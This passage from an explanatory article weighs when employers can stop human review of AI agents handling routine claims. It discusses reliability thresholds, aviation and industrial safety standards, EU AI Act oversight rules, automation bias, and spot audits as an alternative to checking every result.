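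An employer can keep the old version as long as the supplier offers it, or test the new one on stored claims before switching. It can run thousands of these tests in a day, but stored claims don't include next month's policy or a new type of receipt. If foreign claims rise from 1% to 20% of the total after the company opens an office abroad, an unchanged agent that struggles with them becomes much less reliable.

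Princeton University recommends retesting at regular intervals, since newer models aren't always more reliable. Given the numbers above, retesting makes it very hard for an agent to qualify for the $10,010 job. An office can show that a model is 93.75% reliable in a day or two, but it might never finish showing 99.975% for any one model.

### What safety engineers do

Other industries set reliability requirements by how bad a failure would be. IEC 61508, a standard for industrial control systems, has four levels. For a safety function that operates only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, the lowest level allows at most one failure in 10 demands, and the highest allows at most one in 10,000. The cost model similarly sets a higher threshold for larger losses.

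Guidance to aircraft makers allows a catastrophic failure about once per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, so aircraft makers rely instead on backup systems, analysis of how parts can fail, and strict control over design. DO-178C, the standard for aviation software, requires extensive testing and predictable behaviour but doesn't set a failure rate for the software itself.

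This approach is harder to apply to agents, since their tasks are open-ended and nobody can trace a wrong action to a line in their design. But employers can copy the separate safeguard. For example, without understanding how the agent works, engineers can thoroughly test a payment system that blocks any transfer above $500.

Researchers at Princeton University suggest that unsupervised work in critical infrastructure, or where failure could be catastrophic, will probably need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%. In March 2026 they considered no agent close to that. The range is their judgement and isn't calculated from losses. In the examples, 99.9% would be much higher than the $50 job needs but too low for the $10,010 job.

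### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context.

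The article sets no success rate and doesn't generally require a person to approve each result. An exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for police and border control. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number.

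Most clerical work probably falls outside these rules. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. An agent that screens job applicants is therefore likely to count, but one that files expense claims normally wouldn't.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet either. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment's text, published by the Council of the EU, mentions delays in preparing the technical standards that companies need in order to comply. Those standards could turn some of the general duties into tests, but Article 14 doesn't require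 them to include a minimum success rate.

The duty to stay alert to over-reliance may also be hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts too much responsibility on the companies that supply AI systems and doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that lead people to trust those systems too much. A reviewer with 500 claims to approve in a morning will probably miss mistakes, even if she understands the risk well.

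### Should people keep checking above the threshold?

The best argument for continuing to review is that nobody knows the true values of *p* and *L*, and wrongly dropping the review can cost far more than wrongly keeping it. Reviewing an agent that doesn't need it wastes at most $2 per task. But if an employer drops the review in the $10,010 job because it believes the agent is right 99.99% of the time, and the true figure is 99%, the decision costs $78 per task. An employer that is unsure should therefore keep reviewing until it has evidence that the agent's reliability is well above the threshold.

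Regular checking has benefits that the formula leaves out. Staff who still handle claims can take over when the agent breaks down, and they notice when the rules no longer make sense. *When Should Users Check?* argues that as errors become rare, checking matters less for catching them and more for keeping people from trusting the agent too much or too little.

But reviewing everything is an expensive way to get these benefits. Suppose the agent in the $10,010 job really is right 99.99% of the time. Reviewing 10,000 results costs $20,000 and catches 0.8 mistakes on average, which saves $8,000. The reviewers may catch even fewer, because they see almost no mistakes and may begin to approve everything. Their signatures would then make the process look safer than it is.

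A 5% audit of the same results costs $1,000 and gives staff regular practice. The remaining $19,000 could fund a payment delay, a spending limit or a closer look at the largest claims. This seems the better use of the money for most routine work, provided the employer responds quickly when an audit finds a problem and has good evidence that the agent is above the threshold.

The case for leaving an agent's work unchecked is less convincing when the result affects somebody's rights. A person who has lost a benefit may reasonably want a human to look at the decision, even if the agent is right 99.99% of the time. The organization using the agent can provide that without reviewing every case, but it needs staff who know the work well enough to hear an appeal and have the authority to overturn the result.
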